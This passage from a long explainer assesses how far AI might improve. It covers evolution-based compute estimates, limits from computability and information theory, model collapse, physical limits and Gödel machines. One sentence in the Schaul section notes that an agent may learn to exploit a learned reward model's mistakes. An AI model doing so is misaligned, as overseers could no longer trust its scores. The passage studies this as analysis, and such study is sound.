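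Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses a similar calculation in a forecast of *transformative AI*, meaning roughly AI that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations per second. With 10<sup>21</sup> such animals alive at a time, that makes 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, or 10<sup>41</sup> operations over the roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds since the first neurons. The low inputs in the table give almost the same total, about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>. This agreement is only weak evidence for either total, because both rest on rough counts of small animals and on an amount of computation per neuron that could be billions of times higher.

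Cotra called this the evolution anchor. She doubted that it was the right one to use, and it served mainly as the top of her range. She gave a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need even more computation. Her preferred estimates, which extrapolated from existing neural networks, had medians between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup> operations. The largest 2019 training run she cites, for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, used about 10<sup>23</sup>. Training runs have grown a great deal since, but even one a million times larger than AlphaStar's would use only a trillionth of the computation in the evolution anchor.

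She also used AlphaStar to argue that training is far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's whole training run amounts to less than one second of evolutionary history, so if the two were equally efficient, it should be only about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. The argument is fair for particular skills but weaker for general intelligence, since AlphaStar could only play one game.

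Later critics revised the anchor both up and down. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt (2024), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review, list proposals as high as 10<sup>60</sup> operations, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Their own upper bound is much lower, at about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>. This is how much computation all the energy that the Earth received from the Sun could power at the efficiency of a human body. Estimates this far apart are no use for predicting when machines will reach human level.

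### The problem of the lucky planet

All these figures assume that rerunning Earth's history once would be enough to produce human-level intelligence. If evolution produced such intelligence on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced them, as we do, because everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*. If Earth was that lucky, rerunning its history once would almost certainly fail.

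How much this weakens the argument depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. In one thought experiment, a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails only 1% are, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, you also favour possibilities in which more people exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which cancels the first effect and leaves the odds even.

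The second rule would quickly rescue the evolutionary argument. Under this rule, we should be nearly certain that intelligence evolves easily, because far more planets would then contain observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this may seem objectionable, because it draws a strong conclusion about biology from hardly any biological evidence. The rule also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided that we initially give that idea a probability above zero.

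Under the first rule alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, but the rest of the evolutionary record still is, because observers could have existed without it.

### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Humans could have evolved even if octopuses had never become intelligent. The last common ancestor of the two lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows evolved similar abilities after their line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants did so after theirs split from ours about 100 million years ago. So it was evidently not very hard to get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal, at least on Earth.

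This evidence is incomplete. Slides by Shulman, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. Intelligence like that of a crow or an octopus may evolve easily, while the step from there to human level is very hard. Or the worm-like ancestor may have had an unusually good nervous system that happened to be easy to extend, and all its descendants inherited it. Shulman and Bostrom compare the last possibility to eyes, which evolved many times but always with the same light-sensitive proteins, already present in the common ancestor. The absence of a second human-level species may not show that this level is hard to reach, because the first species to get there would probably take over the niche before another could.

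The time intelligence took to evolve is separate evidence, and at first it seems to count against machines getting there. The Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, and intelligence took over 4 billion of them to appear. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that it would be an odd coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took far less time, we should expect to have appeared much earlier. A far longer typical time fits what we see, because the few planets where intelligence evolved at all would look like ours. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

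But the same reasoning limits how many very unlikely steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails. In a successful attempt, the three longest times might be 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, so it is hard to tell from the times which lock was the hardest. When an attempt succeeds, the hard steps each take about the same amount of time, and about that much time is left at the end.

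For *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. So among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so in the first four-fifths of the habitable period, as on Earth, is about 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. For seven steps this is 21%, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson. For a hundred steps it is about one in five billion. Under this model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

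The weakness of this argument is that it limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10<sup>1000</sup> would leave the same timing. If that step was the origin of life, engineers don't need to repeat it, but if it was the first neuron, it might matter, because a model of a neuron could leave out something important. Together with the evidence from animals, the timing makes it less likely that the great difficulty lay in the part engineers have to copy, which is all Shulman and Bostrom claim.

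### What selection can find in feasible time

These arguments rely on history to infer how hard something is to evolve. Another approach is to work out mathematically what variation and selection can achieve. Evolution can't try every design in turn, even across a whole planet. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have ever lived. Just 133 yes-or-no choices allow about 10<sup>40</sup> designs.

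Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asks which functions selection can reach with far fewer trials. In his model, an organism has *n* inputs, such as whether each of *n* proteins is present, and each combination of inputs has a best response. The organism's circuit scores 1 when it gives the best response and −1 when it doesn't, and its performance is its average score. A class of functions is *evolvable* if mutation and selection can get close to any function in the class from any starting point, and the population and number of generations needed grow like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>, rather than like 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

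Suppose the best response is "yes" exactly when inputs 1 and 4 are both on, and all combinations of inputs are equally common. A circuit that always answers "yes" is right a quarter of the time and scores −0.5. A mutation that makes it answer "yes" only when input 1 is on raises the score to 0.5, while one that makes it check the irrelevant input 2 instead raises the score only to 0. Selection can therefore favor the circuit that checks input 1, and adding a check of input 4 completes the function. Valiant proves that functions of this kind, which check whether every input in some set is on, are evolvable when all combinations are equally common.

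Now suppose the best response is "yes" when an odd number of the inputs in some unknown set are on. This is a *parity function*. A circuit that computes the parity of any other set is right exactly half the time and scores 0, even if its set is wrong by only one input. Selection therefore can't favor circuits that are closer to the correct one. Valiant shows that evolving arbitrary parity functions would take an exponentially large population or number of generations.

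Complex things can still evolve. Once one function has evolved, later ones can use its output as an input, and complexity can build up without limit as long as each layer is useful by itself. In the Avida experiment, this happened when the researchers rewarded the simpler functions, but not when they didn't. However, Valiant attributes the useful layers in nature to a "serendipitous" combination of the environment and earlier stages. His theory explains how a brain could evolve without any wildly improbable mutation, but not how often the right series of stages occurs on a planet.

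The theory also gives a reason to think that engineers can do better than natural selection. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) reports that a class is evolvable in Valiant's sense exactly when one can learn it by asking only how well each guess correlates with the right answers. Learning methods that can look at individual examples learn parity easily, because each example gives an equation and a computer can solve the equations together. A program with better information can therefore easily solve some problems that selection cannot. These are theorems about an idealised model, and *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) notes that few people have tested it even in simulation.

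Another obstacle is the time evolution can take to reach a fitness peak. Biologists often picture evolution as a climb up a landscape in which height stands for fitness, ending at a local peak where no single mutation helps. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, Artem Kaznatcheev showed that interactions between genes can make the way up hard to find. A population soon reaches a peak on an easy landscape, but on a hard one it can't reach even a local peak in feasible time, as *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) restates the result. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) similarly found that on many landscapes the time to find a new function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic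 sequence, even when broad slopes lead towards it.

Brains did evolve, so these results don't prove that they were too hard to evolve. Nobody has shown which kind of landscape our ancestors were on. But Kaznatcheev's result undermines the assumption that an organ that has evolved for a long time must be close to the best of its kind. On a hard landscape, a population can keep improving for billions of years in an unchanging environment and still be far from any peak.

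### Learning from people instead of repeating their evolution

Current language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, so they start from the products of evolved brains and accumulated cultural knowledge rather than from a primitive nerve net. Valiant anticipated the need for this kind of data when he suggested treating human-level performance as a learning task. The training data would have to cover what our ancestors learned through evolution as well as what a person learns in a lifetime.

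The computation needed to repeat evolution is therefore at most an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level AI. It is an upper bound only if intelligence did not evolve on Earth through extraordinary luck and simulating the environment takes little computation.

We don't know how much of evolution's work the text contains. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra equates to about a hundred human lifetimes of reading. People learn to use language from far less, so evolution evidently gave them a way of learning that GPT-3 did not pick up from its data. Cotra thought such efficient learning might be one of the abilities that take a lot of computation to find.

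### Is human level a natural stopping point?

Evolution may show that human-level intelligence is possible, but its failure to produce anything smarter in billions of years doesn't show that nothing much smarter is possible. Natural selection stops favouring a bigger or better brain when the extra food it needs, the slower growth and the more dangerous births reduce the number of offspring by more than the better brain increases it. Where that happens depends on how our ancestors lived. Birth doesn't limit the size of a data centre, and its owners can supply it with millions of times the power of a brain if they think the results are worth paying for.

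We are also the first species on Earth to reach this level of intelligence. A species can start to study intelligence as soon as it is barely clever enough, so we should not be surprised to be near the bottom of the range that makes science possible. The last stretch of our evolution, from an ancestor we share with chimpanzees, took only six million years, and nothing suggests that further improvement had become impossible by the end of it.

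A larger machine would need a suitable organisation as well as more parts. Elephants don't do science, even though their brains are about three times as heavy as ours.

Machines have a clearer advantage in speed. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a typical person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something. Even the cells of Thompson's 1990s chip responded in under five nanoseconds. A neuron does more than a logic gate, so a machine would not think faster by the same ratio, but a program that matched a person could run faster on better hardware. Physics limits computation, but the brain seems to be far from that limit. Ahuja and Schmidt's figures imply that it uses at least ten thousand times the theoretical minimum energy for what it does.

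Copying may matter most in practice. Cotra assumes that an intelligent person takes about 32 years to reach peak productivity. Most of what that person has learned disappears when they die. Once a company has trained a program, it can copy everything the program has learned onto as many machines as it can afford. If one copy later learns something useful, the company can copy that to the others too.

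A better reason to expect a slowdown near human level is that a system trained to imitate people has few examples of work better than the best people's. It can still exceed any one of them in breadth, because it trains on more text than any person has read. Systems can also learn in ways other than imitation. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago, and AlphaStar went through the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of training. Human examples set no upper limit where a computer can score the result, but progress past human level could be much slower in subjects where only people can judge the answer.

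None of this shows how much better than a person a machine could think. Speed and copying help most with large amounts of work that many workers can share, and least with problems that require an idea none of the copies can have. For example, a thousand copies of a mediocre chess player would not be enough to beat a grandmaster.

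## What limits on self-improvement have been proved?

No program can solve certain problems, however often it rewrites itself, and physics limits how much any machine can compute. Most of the proved limits also apply to people or are far above what a person can do. The limits that could keep a machine below human level are on what it can learn without outside tests or data.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

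The *halting problem* is to determine, from a program's code and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no single program can answer it correctly for every case.

The proof starts by assuming that someone has written a program H that always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program halts on a given input. It would then be easy to write a program D that takes any program's code and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. D loops for ever if H reports that the program halts, and halts if H reports that it doesn't. When D is run on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports about it. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with every program down the side and the same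 programs' codes along the top, D does the opposite of each program at the diagonal entry, where the program meets its own code.

The proof assumes that H must give a definite answer for every possible program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right about many programs, and programmers often prove that a particular program will finish. No one has shown that people can solve the halting problem either. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have tried for centuries to find out whether one does.

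*Rice's theorem* extends the result to almost everything we might want to know about what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Suppose a tester could always determine whether a program plays perfect chess. To find out whether some program P halts, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, plays perfect chess. The new program plays perfect chess exactly when P halts, so the tester would solve the halting problem.

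Yampolskiy applies this theorem to a system that searches all possible code for a more intelligent version of itself. No test for intelligence could work on every program such a system came across. He accepts that the theorem doesn't stop people from checking a program they designed for a purpose. The Gödel machine is consistent with the theorem because it makes only changes it can prove beneficial, which means it misses some good ones.

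If enough is known about a program in advance, a few tests can guarantee that it gives the right answer for infinitely many inputs. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks when a program that learns a rule from a teacher has seen enough answers to do without the teacher. In one example, the rule adds up some of a number's last three binary digits and reports whether the total is odd, but the program doesn't know which digits. This is a parity function, the kind that selection in Valiant's model can't find. The answers for 1, 2 and 4 always show which digits the rule uses, because each of these numbers has a single 1 among its last three digits. Those three tests therefore guarantee the right answer for every number. The answers for 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) may not be enough, because they can be the same whether the rule uses the last two digits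 or only the third from the end.

But Lu also proves that no program can find a sufficient set of tests for every pair of programs. Suppose one program always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on input *t* if some program P halts within *t* steps, and 0 otherwise. If P never halts, the two always give the same answer. If P halts after a trillion steps, they differ only on inputs of a trillion or more. Tests certain to reveal any difference would also reveal whether P halts.

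### Self-revision stays within the computable

Lu proves that a program cannot escape these limits by rewriting itself, however many times it does so. Any yes-or-no problem that a self-revising system comes to solve is one that some program could solve, given unlimited time and memory and access to whatever outside source of answers the system can consult. This holds even if the system replaces its evaluator, its interpreter and the procedure that makes the revisions.

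One fixed program can simulate the whole history of a self-revising system. It stores the current version of the system as data, carries out one step at a time, and swaps in the new version whenever the system rewrites itself. The simulator gives the same final answer as the system. The system therefore can't solve the halting problem for programs with the same resources, since no fixed program can.

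The result assumes that every revision is a computable step, and it counts all outside help as a resource. If an outside source could supply answers that no program can compute, a program that only forwarded questions to it could solve problems that no amount of rewriting would let a program solve on its own. A finite set of training data can't have this effect, because a programmer could have included the same data in the program at the start.

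As far as anyone knows, this limit is very far above human level. The class contains every problem that a digital computer could solve, so it includes everything that either a pocket calculator or a superintelligence running on ordinary chips could do. Lu points out that staying inside it "places no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". In his example, a program keeps a growing table of answers it has worked out. The number of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, but the program always stays in the class.

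*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, draws the stronger conclusion from an earlier version of this work that internal revision can't produce the qualitative jump in capability assumed in accounts of recursive self-improvement. That is right only if the jump means solving uncomputable problems. Nothing suggests that human evolution since our common ancestor with chimpanzees required a jump of that kind.

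### Wiedermann's hierarchy

Mathematicians sort undecidable questions into levels, called the arithmetic hierarchy, by how many times the question switches between "there is" and "for every". The halting problem is on the first level, Σ<sub>1</sub>, because a program halts if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. The next level, Σ<sub>2</sub>, includes the question of whether there is an input on which, for every number of steps, a program is still running.

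According to Yampolskiy, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued that minds form an infinite hierarchy of this sort, with Σ<sub>2</sub> as an upper bound on human-level intelligence. In his view, future machines would solve the same problems as people, only faster and more reliably. They wouldn't reach higher levels, because that would take information that no program can compute.

One way to make sense of placing people near uncomputable problems is a classical result that Lu restates, about programs that may change their answers. To decide whether a program P halts, such a program can first answer that P never halts, then run P and switch its answer if P stops. It changes its answer at most once and is right in the end, but nobody can tell whether a "never halts" answer is final. All the problems that programs can solve in this weaker sense lie within Wiedermann's bound.

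A program can revise its beliefs without knowing whether it has finished, just as people do, so this ability gives people no advantage. An upper bound doesn't show that anyone reaches it. If Wiedermann is right, machines can't solve kinds of problems that people can't, but they can still be faster and more reliable, which for most purposes would be enough to count as superintelligence.

### How much information can a closed program gain?

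Another kind of limit applies to a system that gets no outside help. In a 2008 mailing-list post, *Is there a model for RSI?*, the programmer Matt Mahoney asked for a model of self-improvement in such a system. He excluded genetic algorithms, because their fitness function comes from outside, and agents that receive information on how to improve.

Mahoney's later proof, which Yampolskiy summarises, uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. In his model, each program writes its own successor, and each successor is better at reaching a fixed goal. He showed that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. The first program and the number *n* are enough to specify the *n*th program, because running the first produces the second, running the second produces the third, and so on. Writing the number one million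 takes 20 binary digits, so after a million generations the program's complexity can exceed the first one's by only about 20 bits, plus a constant.

A machine can produce a more complex one, though some writers have claimed otherwise. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc, in which a machine copies itself but adds one to a model number stored in the copy. All its descendants are different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some descendants must be more complex.

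A higher model number doesn't make a machine cleverer, which is the main weakness of the argument from complexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, points out in *Complexity and Intelligence* that random noise has the highest complexity. Very valuable things can also have low complexity. A short program could list every possible formal proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If there is such a proof, that program specifies it completely. But the program would take far too long to run, so mathematicians are still looking for a proof, as they have been since 1859.

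Yampolskiy also sketches a general proof that no program can make itself more capable. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so the original program could already solve it, which contradicts the assumption. This proof ignores time in the same way. A reply to a similar argument, *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, grants that a program may be able to simulate any machine it can build, but notes that the real machine could run much faster than the simulation. A change that cuts the time to solve a problem from a million years to a day is a practical improvement.

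The information limit does matter for facts about the world. Lu describes a person who secretly chooses 0 or 1, where nothing the system can observe depends on the choice. No amount of intelligence can guarantee the right answer. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) discusses the general rule, called the *data-processing inequality*, that processing observations can't increase the information they contain about the thing observed.

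Computation can still reveal information that nobody has found yet. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a row of 1,024 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. It takes 10 bits to specify the position of the 1. A program with time to check half the positions gains 5.5 bits on average, while one that can check them all gains the full 10 from the same row. So an isolated system could in principle go very far in mathematics, where theorems follow from the axioms. It would do much worse in medicine, where someone has to give a drug to patients to find out whether it works.

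### No free lunch, and problems that stay hard

The *no-free-lunch theorems* concern searches that begin with no knowledge of the problem. All search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. In the exercise of finding the number from 0 to 31 with the largest square, suppose we replace the squares with 32 different scores assigned at random. The score of one number then gives no useful information about how the others rank against each other. Any method that never tries the same number twice will need 16.5 tries on average to find the one with the highest score.

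Yampolskiy uses the theorems to argue that searching all possible minds would be hopeless because we have no information with which to narrow the search. But we do have some information, since similar programs usually behave similarly, many learning methods already work, and the tasks we care about come from a highly regular world. The theorems show that every successful learner relies on assumptions. They can't show that machines will stay below human level, because they also apply to brains, which evidently have assumptions that suit this world.

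Programs already play checkers perfectly, so greater intelligence can't improve their play. For many other problems, including finding the shortest route through a set of cities, most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time. (This conjecture, P ≠ NP, has no accepted proof.) If the best method takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for *n* cities, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. Yampolskiy notes that for such problems, adapting the solution to a slightly different case is provably as hard, in general, as finding a new one.

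He concludes that better solutions to these problems will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. This goes too far, because the theory is about exact answers in the worst case, and a cleverer method can often find a nearly perfect route in a typical case. People can't solve the worst cases either. These results make it likely that machines will be only slightly better than people at some tasks, but they give no reason to expect machines to be worse.

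### Training on one's own output

In early experiments, models trained on generated data got worse. This matters for self-improvement because language models can generate any amount of training data without outside help. Researchers trained one model on text or images, trained the next on the first model's output, and so on. The models lost rare features of the original data and amplified distortions, an effect known as *model collapse*. Zenil and colleagues review this work and stress that the outcome depends on how the generated data is used. Collapse is a danger when it replaces the old data, but researchers could prevent the decline by adding it to the old data instead.

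Their own argument starts from what happens when training goes perfectly. Suppose a successor trains only to predict the output of its predecessor. If Q stands for the probabilities that the predecessor gives to each possible output, and R for the successor's, then

average loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the predecessor's output is, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between predecessor and successor and is zero only when they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. A successor that differs from its predecessor has failed at its task, and there is no reason to expect the difference to be an improvement.

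In practice, each successor learns from only a finite sample, so diversity is steadily lost. In the simplest model, each generation draws *N* examples from the one before and adopts their frequencies as its own. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*N* per generation. With 1,000 examples, about 37% of the diversity is left after 1,000 generations and less than 1% after 5,000. With a billion examples, losing half would take about 700 million generations, so the overall loss is tiny at the scale of modern training. Rare outputs are much more likely to be lost. An output expected once per sample has a 37% chance of not appearing, and once it is gone, no later generation can recover it from its predecessor.

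Outside data can correct this. Zenil and colleagues consider a model in which generation *t* takes a share α<sub>t</sub> from a true source and the rest from its predecessor. Each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α<sub>t</sub>. An earlier version of the argument, which Chen and colleagues report, required that the outside share not shrink to zero. The current version corrects this by allowing the share to shrink to zero as long as its total over all generations is infinite. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the error after 99 generations is a hundredth of what it was, and keeps falling towards zero. If they shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the error never falls below half its original size. With finite samples, the error still tends to zero if the shares have an infinite total and the number of outside examples in each generation grows without limit.

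Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". This sounds like a much bigger claim than the mathematics supports. They use the term to mean building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them, and they accept that a neural network which does this would count. They also think that leading AI developers already build some of it into their systems, and they name Fable and Astra as examples. They have shown that a system doesn't improve by imitating itself, but not that systems which also test their ideas will stop improving.

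A model can also be a poor judge of its own output. Zenil and colleagues compared how 26 language models predicted digit sequences produced by simple programs. The part of the predictions that no mixture of those programs could explain was more similar between models of the same family (a correlation of 0.47) than between models of different families (0.29). The researchers call this finding exploratory, but it suggests that a judge from the same family as the model it checks may share some of the errors it is supposed to catch.

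### Schaul's conditions for learning in a closed system

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a more hopeful view in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He considers an agent in a system that receives nothing from outside. An observer judges the agent's performance but can't pass the verdict back in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute score inside the system. Schaul argues that the agent can still master any ability if it has good enough feedback, coverage and scale.

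Feedback means that the internal score must be informative and continue to match what the observer wants. Coverage means that the agent must keep producing experience varied enough to include everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, because a score can reward a behaviour that the agent never tries. In the Avida control runs, for example, the function EQU carried a large reward but never evolved. Scale means enough computing power and memory. Schaul concludes that if the other two conditions hold, only the amount of resources limits how far the agent can improve.

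Schaul imagines a system that contains a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an agent that earns a point for each new proof the checker accepts. The agent also invents smaller results and stores them for later use. It learns which of these are useful and proves more of the collection, until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. This is consistent with Mahoney's bound, because the axioms already determine which proofs are valid. He admits that the example avoids most of the difficulty, since few subjects have anything like a proof checker.

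Schaul finds that none of the usual ways to train a language model gives good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting the next word can't take a model beyond its training data. Human preferences come from outside the system. A second model trained to imitate those preferences can run inside it, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. He proposes having the agent play many narrow language games, each with its own reliable score, and eventually invent new ones. He leaves open how a system that designs its own games would tell which are worth playing.

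Schaul also argues that self-modification cannot lower the best result a system can achieve, because the system can always set any part that designers unfreeze back to its old value. The result it actually achieves may still be worse. The digital population that controlled its own mutation rate, for example, could have kept the old rate, but it lost the ability to evolve.

He argues for the conditions in a position paper and doesn't prove a theorem. They seem right, but most of the work remains to be done, because nobody knows how to build much of what "good enough feedback on every ability we care about" would require.

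### Systems that work are not closed

These arguments all concern closed systems, which hardly anyone builds. A chess program can generate all its own training games, but the rules of chess determine who won. A program that rewrites code for speed can run the result and time it. Zenil and colleagues accept that such systems can improve with no human-made data, because their own output doesn't determine whether they succeed. An automated laboratory would be even more open, since each experiment brings in new information.

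Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work they surveyed improves a system against a fixed outside standard. They cite an influential result by Huang and colleagues that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. Almost every newer system for revising answers gets outside feedback, for example by running the code or looking up a source. The survey also describes a study of literary translation with nine language models, in which having a model revise a draft improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. The revisions moved the text towards the model's own habits, much as the mathematics of self-imitation would suggest.

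The survey covers only published research. AI companies keep much of their work private, and this is the survey's most important gap. Chen and colleagues also note that nobody knows the minimum outside signal needed to sustain improvement in a real system. Zenil's formula gives this minimum only for a simple model where the outside data is always correct and the goal is to match it.

Lack of feedback is the limit most likely to keep a machine below human level, though its effect depends on the subject. In mathematics and programming, checks take little time or computing power, so a system can run millions of them. Feedback on which research problem is worth ten years of work comes slowly if at all, and a system that learns mainly from its own opinions could well remain a worse judge than an experienced scientist. But people learn such things from the same world, and nothing in the proofs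 prevents a machine from running experiments too. Waiting for results and paying for the computing power to get them would then limit how fast the machine improves more than how capable it can become.

### Physical limits

Physics sets limits on energy, speed and memory. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain's 20 watts would therefore pay for at most

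20 / (3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second.

The brain has perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> connections between neurons, at the high end of common estimates, and each carries about one signal per second on average. The brain therefore uses about seven million times as much energy per signal as the minimum needed to erase one bit. A signal probably does more than one bit's worth of work, but even if it did the work of 700 erasures, the brain would be using ten thousand times the minimum energy. A machine at the limit could then do the same work on two thousandths of a watt. Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory use even less.

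The limits on speed are even more remote. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann used mass-energy equivalence and quantum mechanics to estimate that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second. In 2000, Seth Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could perform about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second and store about 10<sup>31</sup> bits. Nobody could build this machine, since all its mass would have to turn into energy at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Practical limits will appear long before that, but many of them could lie between 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second and 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

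Energy could be a serious obstacle to crude methods, though. Cotra estimated that rerunning evolution would take about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the minimum energy would be about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules, roughly half of what the world uses in a year. Real chips use far more than the minimum, so anyone trying to reach human level this way would run out of electricity first.

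## How can a program tell that a change to itself is an improvement?

A program that rewrites itself needs a way to evaluate changes, and the strictest way is to accept only changes proven to be improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-rewriting program designed around this rule. The design has stayed theoretical, and the systems that rewrite their own code today use tests instead.

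### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm that controls a robot. It can rewrite both. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the resources that computation uses and whatever the designers know about the environment. Other axioms define a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. One axiom might specify that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input digits are both 1.

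The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. Its instructions let it extend a proof only in valid ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. When it proves that running a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code unchanged, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

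Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is *globally optimal*, because the value of leaving the code alone includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later by continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 10% faster but delete a routine that was about to find a way to double its speed. If enough time remains to benefit from the doubling, waiting is worth more, so the machine can't prove that it should switch.

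"Optimal" here is relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search strategy. A machine that never finds a proof keeps its original code, however bad. Schmidhuber thinks we shouldn't worry about missing unprovable improvements, because people can't do much without a proof either. This is the weakest part of his case, because programmers constantly adopt changes they can't prove beneficial after trying them and finding that they work.

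### The cost of proof and the Löb obstacle

Listing all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs programs that write proofs, since a short program can write a very long proof. Its running time is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. In the usual form of this search, each extra binary digit in a program halves its share of the computing time. A proof-writing program of 100 binary digits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, would get roughly one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of that time. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to prove that the change was worthwhile.

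Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a machine uses a proof system T and wants to build a successor that also uses T. The successor will act only when it has proved in T that the action is good. The machine can't foresee all of these proofs, so it needs a general guarantee:

if T proves "this action is good", then the action is good.

Although the machine already relies on T, a consistent T can't prove in advance that whatever it proves is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T can prove S itself. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

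Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle to self-modification in 2013. A program can get around it by giving its successor a weaker proof system, which T can prove sound. But the successor then needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Some rewrites avoid the problem, such as replacing a routine with one that provably gives the same answers with less computation. The problem arises when the value of a rewrite depends on what the successor will prove later, as it would in a long chain of improvements.

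The Löb obstacle limits what a system can prove about its successor, not how capable the successor can be. A system that relies on good evidence doesn't need such a proof, but it will sometimes accept a bad change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

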